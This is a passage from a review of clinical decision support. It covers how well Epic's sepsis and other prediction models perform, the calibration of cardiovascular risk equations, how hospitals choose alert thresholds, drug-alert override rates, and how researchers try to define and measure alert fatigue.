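The PPV figures are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, yet its PPV there was little more than half of that under Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many patients met the SEP-1 definition. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC would expect a higher PPV under SEP-1. The same alert can also count as true under the definition a researcher uses and false under the one an official uses to audit the hospital's sepsis care.

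Hospitals also differ in what they measure and when. Epic advises against relying on the second version's scores in the first hour of care until a complete blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. Busy emergency departments can't always get the result within an hour. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Between 10 and 30 percent of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and without a blood count, so they had no reliable score beforehand. The study excluded these patients, so its accuracy figures don't count them as missed.

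Such differences exist even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared septic and non-septic patients in nine services of a single institution. In the emergency department, 95 percent of the clinical variables differed significantly between the two groups, compared with 38 percent in intensive care. Some of that gap may arise because intensive care had fewer patients. But only lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, was linked to sepsis in every service.

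### Alerts that come after treatment has begun

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at ten o'clock and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model counts antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so the patient's score rises and an alert appears at half past ten. At eleven the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation counts the alert as a correct prediction made half an hour in advance, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before it appeared.

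Kamran and colleagues used 77,582 stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020 to measure how much of the first Epic model's accuracy came from cases like this. They looked for the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85 percent of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. They then scored the model three times, each time with less of the record.

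| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model was no better than chance by the last measure, but a hospital that evaluated it on patients' whole stays would have seen an AUROC of 0.87 and thought it excellent.

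Any model might do worse early in a stay, when the record holds little information. To test this, the team built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but less than that of Epic's model, which fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Scarce data therefore probably explain much of the decline, and the reliance on clinicians' orders explains some of the rest.

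Alerts also came late in two county emergency departments in Texas. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 encounters there and found that the median alert came zero minutes before the onset of sepsis.

### Epic's other models

The sepsis model is the weakest of the Epic clinical models in the meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues, which covers 22 studies, 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. They pooled the AUROCs that researchers outside Epic had measured and compared them with Epic's own figures.

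| Epic model | Pooled AUROC | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Unplanned Readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |

The Deterioration Index does about as well as Epic reports. For the other three models, Epic's confidence intervals are entirely above the pooled ones. The true gap could be larger, because hospitals that get poor results may be less likely to publish them. Results also varied widely between sites. For every model, at least 93 percent of that variation was beyond what chance would explain, so an average of 0.79 is a poor guide to how well a model will perform at a given hospital.

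A model with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In one study at seven hospitals, the Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.80. A threshold of 41 caught half of the deteriorations, with a PPV of 6 percent. Raising the threshold to 54 increased the PPV to 14 percent but reduced the share of deteriorations caught to 24 percent.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns first-generation models, so it supports only limited conclusions about Epic's current products. Patel and colleagues knew of only one published study of a second version. But the older models still matter. Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one.

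### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released the new version in 2022. It replaces the original regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own past patients. Two large studies appeared in JAMA Network Open in early 2026.

Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits, at four American health systems that had retrained the model locally and switched it on. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

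| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

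The new model performed better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, the old model's PPV ranged from 7 to 14 percent. The new model also kept most of its accuracy, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.90, when the team counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures. The old model had failed this test at Michigan.

Between 74 and 87 percent of flagged patients did not have sepsis. MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's, but the model's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was higher at MetroHealth because its specificity was much better there. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, where patients are sicker and often develop sepsis days after admission. The model seems to detect those cases less well.

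The measured alert burden depends heavily on how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. If every score above the threshold set off an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, or four to eight for each one followed by sepsis at any time during the rest of the stay. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total substantially but left the proportion of false alerts high.

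The lead times apply only to patients whom the model flagged correctly. They measure the time before the clinicians' first relevant order, or before the formal onset of sepsis if there was no such order. The paper gives inconsistent ranges for the median lead before formal onset, with 1.9 to 10.3 hours in its results and 1.5 to 9.1 hours in part of its discussion.

The study may also be partly circular, because under Sepsis-3 a patient counts as having sepsis only after a clinician has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, the patient may then meet the definition, and the alert counts as correct. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new model went live, which suggests this effect was small.

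Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They trained the model on about 250,000 of Mass General Brigham's own encounters and ran it in nine hospitals from March to August 2024. At a score of 9, the balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, the model flagged 21 percent of all encounters and caught 82 percent of cases, a median of 3.4 hours before onset. That is about 42,000 flags in five and a half months, or 250 a day across the nine hospitals, of which about 220 would have been false. No threshold gave a PPV above 50 percent.

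The overall AUROC of 0.89 also makes the model look better than it is. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and it is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, where the decision is harder, the AUROC was 0.75. A balanced threshold for that group would have flagged 36 percent of patients, with a PPV of about 20 percent.

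Results are also mixed for scores calculated before treatment. Removing scores that came after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference under the Sepsis-3 definition, but removing those that came after the first lactate order cut the AUROC to 0.75. Neither study measured whether the alerts save lives.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

A model trained at one hospital can perform well at others despite local differences. Duke University's Sepsis Watch, for example, was trained on a single hospital's records from October 2014 to December 2015. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, compared with 0.882 and 0.943 in two earlier tests on Duke's own patients.

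Several features of the test made success more likely. The team, which included the model's developers, used the same definition of sepsis as Duke. It studied only patients who arrived through emergency departments, and only their first 36 hours, the setting where the Epic model also does best. The Michigan study, by contrast, judged Epic's model on inpatients and by a definition it had not been trained on. Sepsis Watch's results therefore show that a model can work well elsewhere when the patients and the definition stay similar. Nobody in these studies compared Sepsis Watch with Epic's new model in the same hospital, so we can't conclude that Sepsis Watch would do better.

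High accuracy did not remove the false alarms. An earlier preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports a PPV of 16 to 24 percent at a sensitivity of 60 percent, close to the new Epic model's 13 to 26 percent. About 3.4 percent of the patients had sepsis, and at that prevalence even a very good model raises several false alarms for each true one.

In the preprint, raising the threshold reduced false alarms, but the model missed more cases and found the rest later. At the largest emergency department, with a threshold of 0.1, the model found almost every case, an average of 7.1 hours early, but sent 147 alerts a day with a PPV of 2 percent. At 0.6, it found 84 percent of cases 4.2 hours early, with 29 alerts a day and a PPV of 20 percent. Elsewhere the preprint gives 7 alerts a day at the same PPV. The figure of 29 is more plausible, because the department saw roughly 166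 patients a day, of whom about five or six would have had sepsis. At a PPV of 20 percent, finding four or five of them takes more than 20 alerts.

### Heart risk and the wrong baseline

A model can rank patients well by risk and still estimate every patient's risk incorrectly. The best-known example is the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. Many American clinicians have used them to decide who should take a statin, commonly with a threshold of 7.5 percent.

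The formula for a patient's ten-year risk is 1 − S^exp(L − M), where S is the share of people with average risk factors who go ten years without an event. Suppose S was 0.95 in the original cohorts but is 0.97 today, because fewer people smoke and more receive treatment. For a patient whose risk factors make exp(L − M) equal to 2, the risk is 9.8 percent with the old value and 5.9 percent with the new one. Only the old value would put the patient above the statin threshold.

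In *Accuracy of the Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk Equation in a Large Contemporary, Multiethnic Population*, Rana, Tabada and colleagues (2016) followed 307,591 adults without diabetes in the Kaiser Permanente health system in northern California. Among those with a predicted five-year risk of 5 percent or more, only 1.85 percent had a heart attack or stroke. Among those with a predicted risk between 3.75 and 5 percent, 0.9 percent did.

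Researchers dispute the size of the overestimate. *Validation of the Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Pooled Cohort Risk Equations* (Muntner, Colantonio and colleagues, 2014) found much better agreement between predicted and observed risk in a national American cohort, at least among people whose statin decisions would depend on the equations. Agreement improved further when insurance claims were searched for events that the cohort study had missed. Some apparent overestimates may come from undercounted heart attacks or from patients starting statins after the prediction. The equations' predictions can be roughly right in one population and several times too high in another.

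The American Heart Association published a replacement, PREVENT, in 2023. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues built it from the data of 3.3 million people and tested it on another 3.3 million (*Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, 2024). PREVENT drops race as a predictor, adds kidney function and also estimates the risk of heart failure. It has been part of the American guideline on high blood pressure since 2025.

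Anderson, Wilson and Sussman (2024), in *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates Using the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Equations*, found that the average ten-year risk in a national sample of adults aged 40 to 75 was 8.0 percent under the old equations and 4.3 percent under PREVENT. If the statin thresholds stayed the same, the number of Americans eligible for a statin to prevent a first event would fall from 45 million to 28 million. Software that reminds doctors to offer statins would then send far fewer reminders, even though no patient's health had changed.

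Even with more data, the new equations did not fit everywhere. Khan and colleagues measured calibration with a slope that equals 1 when observed risk rises by the same amount as predicted risk. For women, the median slope across the test datasets was 1.03, but in the middle half of the datasets it ranged from 0.81 to 1.16.

### Local validation and the choice of threshold

A hospital can test a model on its own patients before any clinician sees an alert. Patel and colleagues recommend at least a silent run, in which the software calculates and stores scores without showing them to clinicians. The study at Mass General Brigham was a silent run. After such a run, staff can count how many alerts each threshold would have produced, how many would have been correct, and how many would have come before the first order for treatment.

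If the model ranks patients well but its risk estimates are too high or too low, the hospital can often correct the baseline and keep the rest of the model. If it ranks them badly, the hospital needs to retrain or replace it. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for retraining its new sepsis model. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months. At that rate, one of them would need almost three years to collect enough, and its patients and routines could change in the meantime.

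Copying another hospital's threshold is risky even when both use the same software. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital like Michigan that used Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many more cases than expected.

To choose a threshold, a hospital must decide how many false alarms it will accept for one true one. Decision curve analysis, which Dutta and colleagues used, turns that judgement into a number called net benefit:

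net benefit = true flags − (false flags × w)

Here w is the harm of one false flag relative to the benefit of one true flag. The first Michigan study had 23 true and 158 false flags per 1,000 stays. If staff would accept nine false alarms for each true one, w is 1/9 and the net benefit is about 5, so the alerts do more good than harm. If they would accept only four, w is 1/4 and the net benefit is about −17, so the hospital would do better without alerts. The break-even point is about seven false alarms per true one.

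The calculation counts every true flag as helpful, which overstates the benefit when clinicians are already treating many of the flagged patients. It also uses a fixed w, although a false alarm does more harm if it leads to unneeded antibiotics than if a nurse can dismiss it after a quick look at the patient. At Mass General Brigham, the new sepsis model had a positive net benefit only at settings where false alarms did little harm.

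## How often are alerts overridden, and is alert fatigue the reason?

Clinicians override most of the drug alerts they receive, but the rate varies widely between studies. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and calculated an average override rate of 79.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. Only five of the 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes, so there is much less evidence about what happens to patients than about how clinicians respond to alerts.

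The rate also depends on the kind of alert. HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* summarises a 2014 study by Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues, who examined 157,483 alerts on about 2 million outpatient medication orders. Prescribers overrode 82,889 of the alerts, or 53 percent. They overrode 85 percent of alerts that proposed a substitute from the approved drug list, 79 percent of alerts based on the patient's age, 78 percent of kidney function alerts and 77 percent of allergy alerts. These rates are well above the average, so prescribers must have accepted other kinds of alert much more often.

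Drug allergy alerts have some of the highest override rates. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2016), in *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, analysed 611,192 drug allergy alerts from two academic hospitals in Boston and found that the override rate rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, reported a rate of 98.9 percent at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital in 2023. Both teams used stored records. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, instead watched prescribers on three cardiology wards of an English hospital and saw them override 69 percent of 199 alerts.

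All of these rates count alerts rather than decisions. The 101,492 allergy alerts in Birmingham concerned only 9,111 patients, an average of 11 each. If a doctor decides once that a patient can safely take morphine and then dismisses the same warning at every new order, that one decision adds many overrides to the total.

### When an override is the right decision

To find out whether overrides were justified, researchers usually ask clinicians who did not treat the patients to review the records for a sample of overrides, using criteria based on guidelines and earlier research. The reviewers may assess whether the alert was relevant to the patient, whether the prescriber's stated reason was sound, or both.

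Reviewers can judge the same override very differently. Suppose a doctor prescribes naproxen to a patient on warfarin and gives "will monitor" as the reason for overriding the warning. A reviewer who accepts that reason will class the override as appropriate. A stricter reviewer will look for a blood test in the following days and class the override as inappropriate if there is none. Reviewers also see only what someone wrote down, so they can miss a conversation in which the doctor told the patient which signs of bleeding to watch for.

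In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent. Differences in standards, and in the alerts themselves, may help explain this range. If clinicians override 80 of every 100 interaction alerts, two or three of those overrides would be inappropriate at the lower figure and more than 72 at the upper figure.

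Overrides of allergy alerts are more often judged appropriate. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in one health system. Clinicians overrode 81 percent of warnings for hospital patients and 77 percent for outpatients, and independent reviewers judged more than 96 percent of the overrides appropriate. The patient had often already tolerated the drug. In Nanji's study, which covered all kinds of drug alert, reviewers judged only about half of the overrides appropriate.

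A high override rate can therefore mean the alerts are bad. In Birmingham, the doctor had ordered the exact drug on the patient's allergy list in only 9.7 percent of alerts. The other alerts appeared because the two drugs belonged to the same class or a related group, such as codeine ordered for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy. In 70 percent of cases the patient had received the ordered drug before, and in 52 percent they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest the hospital could safely suppress many of these alerts. But a record that a nurse gave a drug does not prove the patient tolerated it, and the team did not check for reactions.

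Allergy lists also contain reactions that are not allergies. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, studied 342,338 alerts about opioid painkillers at two Boston hospitals. In 38.2 percent of the alerts, the recorded reaction did not involve the immune system. Many of these reactions were side effects such as an upset stomach, which a doctor may reasonably accept in a patient with severe pain. Clinicians overrode 89.7 percent of the opioid alerts in 2013.

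Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed 382 alerts from a Korean emergency department and judged only 28 of them, or 7.3 percent, clinically relevant. The share for all alerts in the department is probably higher, because the team chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Accepting an alert is also not always a good sign. Doctors did not override 182 of the alerts, and at least 154 of those were irrelevant, since only 28 in the whole sample were relevant.

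Even a system that prevents harm may do so rarely. *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (Pharmaceutical Press, 2026) cites an American analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that set off an alert. The alerts prevented an estimated 402 adverse drug events, 49 of them potentially serious. That is one event for about every 700 alerts and one potentially serious event for about every 5,700. At that rate, a doctor who received 1,000 alerts a year would, on average, prevent a potentially serious event once in almost six years, and might never know that an alert had prevented one.

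### The reasons clinicians give

Many systems ask clinicians for a reason before they can override an alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33 percent) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27 percent). If those doctors did what they said, they followed the alert's advice, but the system still counted their responses as overrides.

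The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are weak evidence, however, because choosing a reason can be as automatic as dismissing the alert. In Birmingham, the most common choice was "interaction noted, will take precautions", at 43 percent. Physicians there told Masud and colleagues informally that they often know an alert is coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. O'Sullivan and colleagues also conclude that answers like "will monitor" are of little use for understanding alert fatigue.

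A randomised trial by Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, compared what doctors clicked with what they ordered. The trial tested an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 American primary care clinics. The alert appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart and offered ready-made orders for a blood pressure drug and a blood test, with an optional referral to a kidney specialist. The doctor had to accept the alert, postpone it to the next visit or give a reason for overriding it.

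The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times (60 percent) and postponed it 182 times (15 percent). They gave these reasons for the overrides:

| Reason | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review the chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with the patient | 179 |
| Other | 81 |
| Will order a different dose | 11 |

The top three reasons account for 88 percent of the overrides, and all three postpone the decision without rejecting the advice. They make sense for an alert that appears before the doctor has spoken to the patient. Some of the 98 free-text comments described clinical facts that the software did not take into account, such as a dangerous swelling after an earlier dose of the recommended type of drug, or normal readings at home. Others came from doctors who thought the decision belonged to a specialist. One doctor objected to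 the timing of the alert, which Epic calls a "best practice advisory" (BPA): "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT".

Despite the overrides, the alert worked. Doctors who could see it signed orders in line with its advice for 49.9 percent of their patients, compared with 34.6 percent among doctors who could not. Their patients' average blood pressure also improved significantly more. Many doctors apparently dismissed the alert and later placed the order another way. An analyst who had only the override rate would probably have recommended switching the alert off.

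### Overload and desensitisation

None of this rules out alert fatigue. Clinicians may have good reasons for most of their overrides and still miss important warnings because they get so many alerts. Researchers have proposed two main explanations of how that happens.

One explanation is overload: clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, so they miss relevant alerts among irrelevant ones. Another is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert each time they see it, even when they aren't busy. Both can happen at once, but they need different remedies. Removing uninformative alerts should help with overload, while retiring old alerts or changing their appearance should help with desensitisation.

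Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found only limited and conflicting earlier evidence on the causes of alert fatigue. In one chart review, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time, which fits the idea that clinicians are overloaded. But a well-known review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the override rate. In another study, doctors' response rate to alerts inviting them to enrol patients in a clinical trial fell from about 50 to about 35 percent over 36 weeks, which supports the idea that doctors become desensitised to repeated alerts.

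Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in a network of health centres in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. The records included 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year.

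If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complex patients or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer reminders. The team could not judge a million alerts by hand, so as a stand-in for uninformative alerts it used repeats, which were alerts the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. The table compares clinicians above and below the median on each measure.

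| Measure | Reminders accepted: clinicians above the median | Reminders accepted: clinicians below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen per year | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Other conditions per patient | 18.9% | 23.5% |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |

The amount of work made almost no difference to acceptance, but clinicians accepted fewer reminders as the number per visit and the share of repeats rose. After adjustment for the other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 percent relative drop in the acceptance rate. A clinician who accepted 20 percent of reminders would therefore be expected to accept 14 percent with one more per visit and about 10 percent with two more. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10 percent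 lower rate. The association with patients' other conditions fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment.

These results fit the overload explanation but don't prove it, because the study compared clinicians with one another and did not change anyone's alerts. Ignoring reminders could also cause clinicians to receive more of them, and more repeats. A vaccine reminder, for example, is likely to return at the next visit if the clinician ignores it and to disappear once the patient has had the vaccine. Clinicians overrode 88 percent of the later instances of a reminder for the same patient when they had overridden the first, compared with 52 percent when they had accepted it. This difference could reflect habit, a lasting clinical reason or both.

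Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by alert overload alone. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured factor, such as having patients who take many drugs.

Clinicians accepted only about 0.3 percent of the drug alerts. That rate had almost no room to fall, so the data could show little about these alerts. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9 percent and physicians 0.2 percent, a gap that remained after adjustment for how ill their patients were. The team suggests that nurse practitioners may rely more on the advice because they have had less training in pharmacology.

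To test desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each. If clinicians grew used to a reminder, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only one of the six followed that pattern, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and its acceptance probably declined because more patients have already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the flu season.

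The study tested only six reminders. Clinicians who already receive 5,000 reminders and drug alerts a year may have stopped paying much attention to them before the new ones arrived. In that case, acceptance would be low from the first day and would not fall further. The study doesn't support the idea that clinicians tire of each new reminder separately, but it can't rule out an earlier, general desensitisation to alerts.

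The study also counted a reminder as accepted only if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested order set. The kidney disease trial showed that clinicians can act on an alert without doing either, so some of the clinicians with low acceptance rates may have followed the advice.

### How doctors describe it

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. They sorted the doctors' accounts by four stages of handling information: noticing an alert, recognising what it is, working out what it means for the patient, and choosing a response.

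Alerts can fail at each stage. Some doctors missed alerts, mostly passive ones. Many recognised an alert by its title, colour or layout and closed it without reading the rest. Others read an alert the first time and afterwards relied on remembering that it was irrelevant, although one admitted that by the next day you would have forgotten which drugs it named. At the last stage, doctors described clicking by reflex, which one compared to "whack-a-mole".

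Several of these accounts sound like desensitisation. Doctors said that alerts had made them anxious at first but the anxiety wore off. Some became more careful after a mistake or a change of role, then slipped back as months passed without an incident. Ancker and colleagues found something different, but they tracked acceptance of six new reminders in New York, while the Australian doctors described how their attitude to alerts in general had changed since they began work.

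Other doctors said they were tired because alerts took too much effort to interpret, and they complained of frustration and lost time. But many did not feel fatigued by alerts they could recognise and dismiss in a moment, and some found these useful as a quick prompt. How quickly or carefully a doctor responds to an alert therefore does not show whether the doctor is fatigued.

The interviews also suggest why doctors respond differently to the same alert. Some paid closer attention when a patient was unstable, but others found those patients' alerts the most tiring because there were so many. Meticulous doctors read more alerts. Doctors dismissed more alerts when they were emotionally drained, when they did not understand the risk, or when the alert concerned a task that was not theirs. Some had never learned how they were supposed to respond and chose an option that seemed to make sense.

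Twenty volunteers can't show how common these experiences are, and people can be wrong about why they act as they do. Newton and colleagues conclude that fatigue is a matter of degree and that researchers should ask clinicians about it as well as count their clicks.

### Falling use over a shift

Clinicians may also lose interest in tools that never interrupt them. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an evaluation, published in Nature Medicine, of SHAKED, a decision support tool built on several large language models. The evaluation ran for four weeks in a busy emergency department with two parallel units and 1,138 patients. Doctors in one unit could open the tool when they wanted advice, and doctors in the other worked as usual.

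Use of the tool fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study period. It also fell within each shift, as the odds that a doctor would open the tool dropped by 28 percent with every additional hour at work. If a doctor had a 60 percent chance of opening it at the start of a shift (odds of 1.5), the chance would be about 29 percent after four hours (odds of 1.5 × 0.72⁴, or about 0.4) and about 10 percent after eight.

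Bad advice probably doesn't explain why doctors used the tool less, since expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Doctors may have decided after a few days that the tool was not worth the time, because it had little visible benefit. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and although consultation time fell by 9.4 minutes, that difference could be due to chance. The odds that doctors would use the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

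Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue. Tired doctors may well skip an optional step, but the department may also fill up as a shift goes on, or doctors may spend the later hours on patients whose cases they have already worked out. The decline is not alert fatigue in the usual sense, because the tool sent no alerts. Still, the result shows that the hour of the day can matter a great deal. The New York study measured workload in patients and visits per year, so it would not have detected a clinician becoming less responsive every afternoon.

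### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers often blame alert fatigue for high override rates, but very few have defined it precisely enough to test the claim. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition, with explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue is present, and found one. Most of the reviews instead reported related figures without explaining how they relate to fatigue. Twelve gave the number of alerts and ten gave override rates, but only three gave the share of overrides that were appropriate or inappropriate.

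The one review that defined alert fatigue used the number of alerts as a stand-in for it. Hospitals can count alerts easily, and the New York results suggest that the number matters. But the count measures a possible cause of fatigue rather than fatigue itself. It also doesn't account for relevance, since twenty useful alerts a day may tire a clinician less than five irrelevant ones.

The same review proposed a better measure for future studies, which combines the rate of inappropriate overrides with evidence of high mental workload or desensitisation. Researchers could measure workload with existing questionnaires. Counting only inappropriate overrides would separate fatigue from justified overrides, and the workload data would help to separate it from ignorance or disagreement. The measure is expensive because it requires both chart reviews and questionnaires. It also can't prove that workload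 caused an error, since a busy doctor may wrongly override an alert for the same reason as a rested one.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and adjusted for other influences. An appropriate response means accepting an alert that calls for a change or overriding one that does not. The fall has to last because a few bad weeks may only reflect a seasonal rush. They reason that fatigue builds up over time, so a hospital where clinicians have always ignored a certain alert probably has a different problem, such as a badly worded message. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this measure yet.

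An invented example shows why the override rate alone is not enough. Two hospitals each produce 1,000 alerts a month, and clinicians at both override 900 of them. In this simplified example, every alert they accept called for a change.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate now | 90% | 90% |
| Alerts that call for a change | 110 | 300 |
| Of these, overridden a year ago | 10 | 30 |
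| Of these, overridden now | 10 | 200 |
| Appropriate responses a year ago | 99% | 97% |
| Appropriate responses now | 99% | 80% |

Hospital A has poor alerts but attentive clinicians. Almost nine in ten of its alerts are irrelevant, and clinicians dismiss those and act on nearly all the rest. Hospital B has better alerts, but its clinicians now miss two thirds of the ones that matter, up from a tenth a year ago. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for that change, although the hospital would first have to rule out others, such as the arrival of many new staff. If its clinicians had missed two thirds from the start, the current figures would be the same but would not point to fatigue.

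The example also shows that the rate of appropriate responses can be high even when clinicians ignore every alert. If clinicians at Hospital A overrode all 1,000 alerts without reading them, 890 of those overrides would still be appropriate. The hospital would score 89 percent, better than Hospital B, while missing every important warning. The rate can also fall when a hospital removes irrelevant alerts. If Hospital B switched off 500 of them and its clinicians behaved exactly as before, its score would drop from 80 to 60 percent. A hospital can avoid both problems by calculating the rate separately for alerts that call for a change.

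Another difficulty is that many hospitals have used alerts for years without recording how clinicians first responded, so they have no baseline. They could instead follow newly hired doctors from their first month, but gaining experience also changes how those doctors respond.

A simpler check, which needs no baseline, is to compare override rates across kinds of alert. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue is more likely if clinicians override every kind at a similar rate, because people who read alerts should respond more often to the serious ones. The two large studies of allergy alerts found different patterns. In Boston, clinicians overrode about 74 percent of alerts about life-threatening reactions, compared with 88 percent of all allergy alerts in 2013, so they distinguished somewhat by severity. In Birmingham, they overrode 98.5 percent of alerts about potentially life-threatening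 reactions and 98.9 percent of the others.

Whether the patient had taken the drug before made no practical difference in Birmingham either. Clinicians overrode 98.9 percent of alerts for patients who had received it and 98.8 percent for patients with no record of it. Earlier tolerance is a good reason to override an allergy alert, but it can't explain why clinicians did so just as often when there was no record of it. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that many of the overrides may be automatic. Some patients with no record of the drug may have taken it at another hospital, and most of the alerts concerned a different drug from the one on the allergy list, so many overrides could still have been correct. The team did not review whether the overrides were appropriate, so it is unknown how many of the 7,990 that involved potentially life-threatening reactions were mistakes.

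## Which features of an alert make clinicians act on it?

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials, most of them randomised, with 1.2 million patients. On average, alerts, reminders and similar on-screen tools raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6), or about one more patient in seventeen. In the typical control group, 39.4 percent of patients received that care, so decision support would raise the figure to about 45 percent and still leave more than half of patients without it.

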